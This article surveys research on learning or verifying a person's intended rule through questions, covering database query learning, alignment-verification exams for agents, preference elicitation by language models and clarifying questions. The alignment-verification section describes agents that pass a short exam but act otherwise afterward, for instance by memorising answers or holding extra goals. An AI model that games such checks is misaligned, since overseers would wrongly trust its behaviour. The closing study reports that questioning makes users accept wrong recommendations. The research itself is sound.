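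Suppose the customer has already written "every chocolate is dark, and at least one has nuts". The program checks this rule by asking about the first and third boxes, for which the matching answers are "yes" and "no". Only this rule gives those answers, so two questions confirm it. That is one fewer than learning the rule takes, and the difference grows quickly. For a query with 20 properties, five conditions and a θ of 1, the learning formula gives about 830 questions and the checking formula gives 5, ignoring constant factors. If the check fails, however, the user still has to find the right query.

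Both results assume that the intended query is in the class. If the customer also wants at least one chocolate without nuts, no qhorn query can express this. The customer would still answer "yes" and "no" to the two boxes, so the program would confirm a query that accepts boxes with nuts in every chocolate.

The bounds also apply only to the number of questions, not the effort of answering them. To stay within n log n questions, the program may have to show boxes with up to n chocolates. If every box has to stay below a fixed size, the number of questions can grow as n².

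### A short exam for an agent's goals

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) applied the contrast between checking and learning to AI agents. In *Value Alignment Verification*, they looked for a short exam, like a driving test, that a person could give to any agent to find out whether its goals match their own. Here the agent answers the questions and the person already knows the rule.

In one example, a robot crosses a grid. The person's reward is 50 points for reaching a green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue cell, which stands for water. The value of a route is a weighted sum w · Φ, where Φ counts how often the route visits each kind of cell (with later visits counting less) and w contains the three weights. If the robot prefers route A to route B, its own weights w′ must satisfy

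w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

Brown and colleagues derive such an inequality for every pair of a best action and a worse one, then drop those that follow from the rest. For this grid, two questions remain: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more white cells, and whether it would rather cross white cells than water.

A robot that gives the right two answers will act optimally by the person's standard anywhere in this grid. This guarantee assumes that the robot is *rational*, meaning that it always chooses actions that maximize its own long-term reward, and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's reward.

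An agent outside the assumed class could easily pass the exam. Suppose a robot also values coins, which are not among the person's features. If no route in the exam contains a coin, the robot gives both right answers, but it may later cross water to reach a coin. A program that stores the two right answers would also pass, whatever it does afterwards. If the person can only watch the robot's actions, even the basic guarantee no longer holds, because a robot that acts partly at random may choose well during the exam and badly the next time.

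Brown and colleagues also proved that two tests can be enough for all environments with the same states and reward. The person must be able to construct two special environments and see the robot's complete policy in each, which reveals far more than two yes/no answers would. In a similar setting, the number of such tests needed to learn the robot's reward grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

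People usually can't write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built exams from answers to preference questions. In a driving simulation with an artificial person, the best exams classified every test case correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a pilot study, an exam built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) later looked at what happens when a feature is unclear. People taught a robot to handle coffee by answering ten preference questions per task. One feature, the distance to a laptop or to a person, was underspecified at the start. Each participant did some tasks after reading an explanation that named this feature, and others without one. Language models have changed the setting more, because they can generate questions in ordinary language without a fixed list of features.

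### Language models as questioners

Email addresses are a good test of whether people can state a rule, because they are familiar but few people could say exactly what makes one valid. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on three topics: what makes an email address valid, which articles a person would like to read, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

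GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes each, using one of three types of question: membership queries about edge cases, such as whether to accept a particular unusual address; yes/no questions about general features, such as whether to allow subdomains; or open questions, such as which special characters to allow. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles, labelled existing examples. All 388 participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from their earlier responses.

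Yes/no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions on all three topics, though there were too few participants to be sure about the moral topic. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less. The questions didn't seem to change what people wanted, since participants who answered them judged the new cases much like those who wrote descriptions.

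For email addresses, only asking about edge cases gave a statistically significant improvement over asking nothing. Using people's written descriptions made predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. This suggests that people can sometimes judge cases better than they can describe the rule. However, each method had 19 to 26 participants, and Li and colleagues note that the drop in performance may be noise.

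Participants could also say more than yes or no. One person, asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters, accepted subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. This answer settled three points. In a yes/no format, either the person would have had to give a misleading answer or the model would have had to ask again.

### Asking programmers about tests

Requests for code often leave out details that matter. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request for a function that finds the elements two lists share, which doesn't specify whether an element that appears twice in both lists should appear once or twice in the result. A system called TiCoder has a language model write several programs and tests, then asks the user whether one of the tests is correct. It chooses the test that splits the programs most evenly. This test is a distinguishing input, but no solver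 has to analyze the programs to find it. TiCoder then discards every program that is inconsistent with the user's answer.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) had 15 programmers do three tasks each, using a different assistant for each task. Each task had five candidate programs, one of them correct. The first assistant showed all five. The second began by asking whether each of two tests was right, and the third began by asking for the correct output of each test.

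| What the programmer did before choosing | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judged two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Judging tests clearly improved accuracy, and both kinds of question reduced mental load. The study was small, so the differences in time and the improvement from supplying outputs could be due to chance.

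Judging a test can be easier than completing it. In one task, the function had to find the smallest non-negative integer missing from a sorted list, which is 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. As Fakhoury and colleagues point out, people might also have accepted a test that wrongly gave 3. The yes/no format may therefore have worked well partly because the proposed answer was right.

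A wrong answer here removes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to skip a question. Keeping programs that disagree with only one answer would also help, but it would require more questions.

They also simulated a user who never makes mistakes. On a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4-turbo's first choice was correct 69.8% of the time without questions, 80.7% after one yes/no answer and 83.1% after five. More answers could not have raised this above 86.9%, because none of the model's 100 candidate programs was correct for the remaining tasks. These models are now old, but the same kind of limit applies to any system that only chooses among programs it has already written.

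### Choosing informative questions

A person's patience is limited, so it matters which questions the model asks. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* using a version of Battleship. One player shoots at ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board and may ask up to 15 questions. A partner who sees the whole board answers only yes or no.

Suppose the true answer is "yes" with probability p, and the partner answers wrongly with probability ε. The expected information from a question is then

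H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

bits, where H is the same measure of uncertainty as in the bound for learning from random errors. With ε at 10%, a question that is equally likely to get either answer provides 0.53 bits. One with a 90% chance of a "yes" provides only 0.21.

To use this formula, Grand and colleagues had a language model propose up to ten questions and translate each into a short program. They ran the programs on many boards that fit the answers so far and chose the question expected to provide the most information. Choosing questions this way cut the share that provided no information from 18.5% to 0.2% for the small model Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

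Better questions alone barely improved the two models' play, because the models didn't make good use of the answers. When the researchers also used the simulated boards to choose each shot and to decide when to ask, Llama-4-Scout beat human players in 82% of comparisons. GPT-5 already asked good questions and gained little from help with its questions or shots. The program can list possible boards in Battleship, but there is no comparable list of everything a user might want.

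A model can learn to choose questions without such a list. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) trained a model to ask for missing information before tasks such as planning a lesson. Human annotators preferred its questions, and it performed best after about five rounds of asking.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested a similar idea on people who could stop at any time. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and had an 8-billion-parameter model question a simulated user who knew the whole description. The reward was the share of hidden details the model recovered. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any questions, training made almost no difference, so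 the model had learned to ask and not just to guess.

In a preregistered study, 76 people then used the original and trained models to recreate photographs. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture, compared with 4.90 with the original, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Answering questions improved the pictures more with the trained model, but the gains were small with both. Similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the original, where the maximum similarity is 1.

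The trained model got more information from each question by asking for more detail. Its questions were about 21 words longer than the original model's, the answers were about 17 words longer, and fewer of the questions called for a yes or no. This is consistent with query complexity, since a description can convey many bits at once. Counting questions therefore understates the work people did with the trained model, as they read and wrote 267 words per picture, compared with 195 with the original.

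### Where people differ from the ideal judge

Participants in the photograph study could answer 15 questions per picture and were offered a bonus for good results, but the median number answered was three. Three yes/no answers can distinguish at most eight rules. Even an n log n method therefore needs too many answers for most casual requests, unless the model starts with good guesses or gets more informative answers.

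Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have communicated enough, so fatigue may not be the main reason. Stopping at that point would explain why people answered fewer questions from the better model. The study's simulated impatient users stopped at random points instead, and training with them brought no clear benefit.

People also make mistakes when the correct answer is in front of them. In Battleship, Grand and colleagues found that 92.5% of human answers were right, excluding questions on which their annotators disagreed. At that error rate, an evenly balanced question provides at most 0.62 bits if errors are independent. Abouzied and colleagues suggest showing users their earlier answers so they can correct a slip, then restarting the learner from the corrected answer. This doesn't help with a persistent error, because the user will still think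 the answer is right.

Some questions have no sensible answer. Abouzied and colleagues describe an early experiment by Lang and Baum in which a program learning to read handwritten digits asked people to classify artificial blends of two digits, which they couldn't do reliably. A database program can avoid this problem by choosing real records, but then it may be unable to ask some useful questions. For example, it can't test two countries of origin separately by showing a chocolate that comes from both.

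A deeper problem is that a person may have no answer until someone asks, like a bidder pricing an unfamiliar bundle. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues review decades of evidence for this from survey research and psychology. People asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, and adding a "don't know" option changed the results dramatically. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". In such cases, asking more questions would only show how people react to the wording.

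This matters for the human ratings used to train language models. Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The apparent target rule therefore depends heavily on whose answers count. This figure alone doesn't show that the remaining raters' verdicts are better, because removing any group of raters can change some close votes.

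Raters can each answer consistently while applying different rules. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the questions would not reveal this difference, but asking the raters to explain their judgments might.

Finally, answering questions can make people less careful judges of the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of its recommendations broke explicitly stated requirements. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. They were also more likely to miss errors in parts of the decision the questions had covered than in other parts. Asking questions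 can therefore teach an assistant more about what a user wants while making the user more likely to accept its errors, so the user's approval afterwards is weaker evidence of a correct result than it seems.
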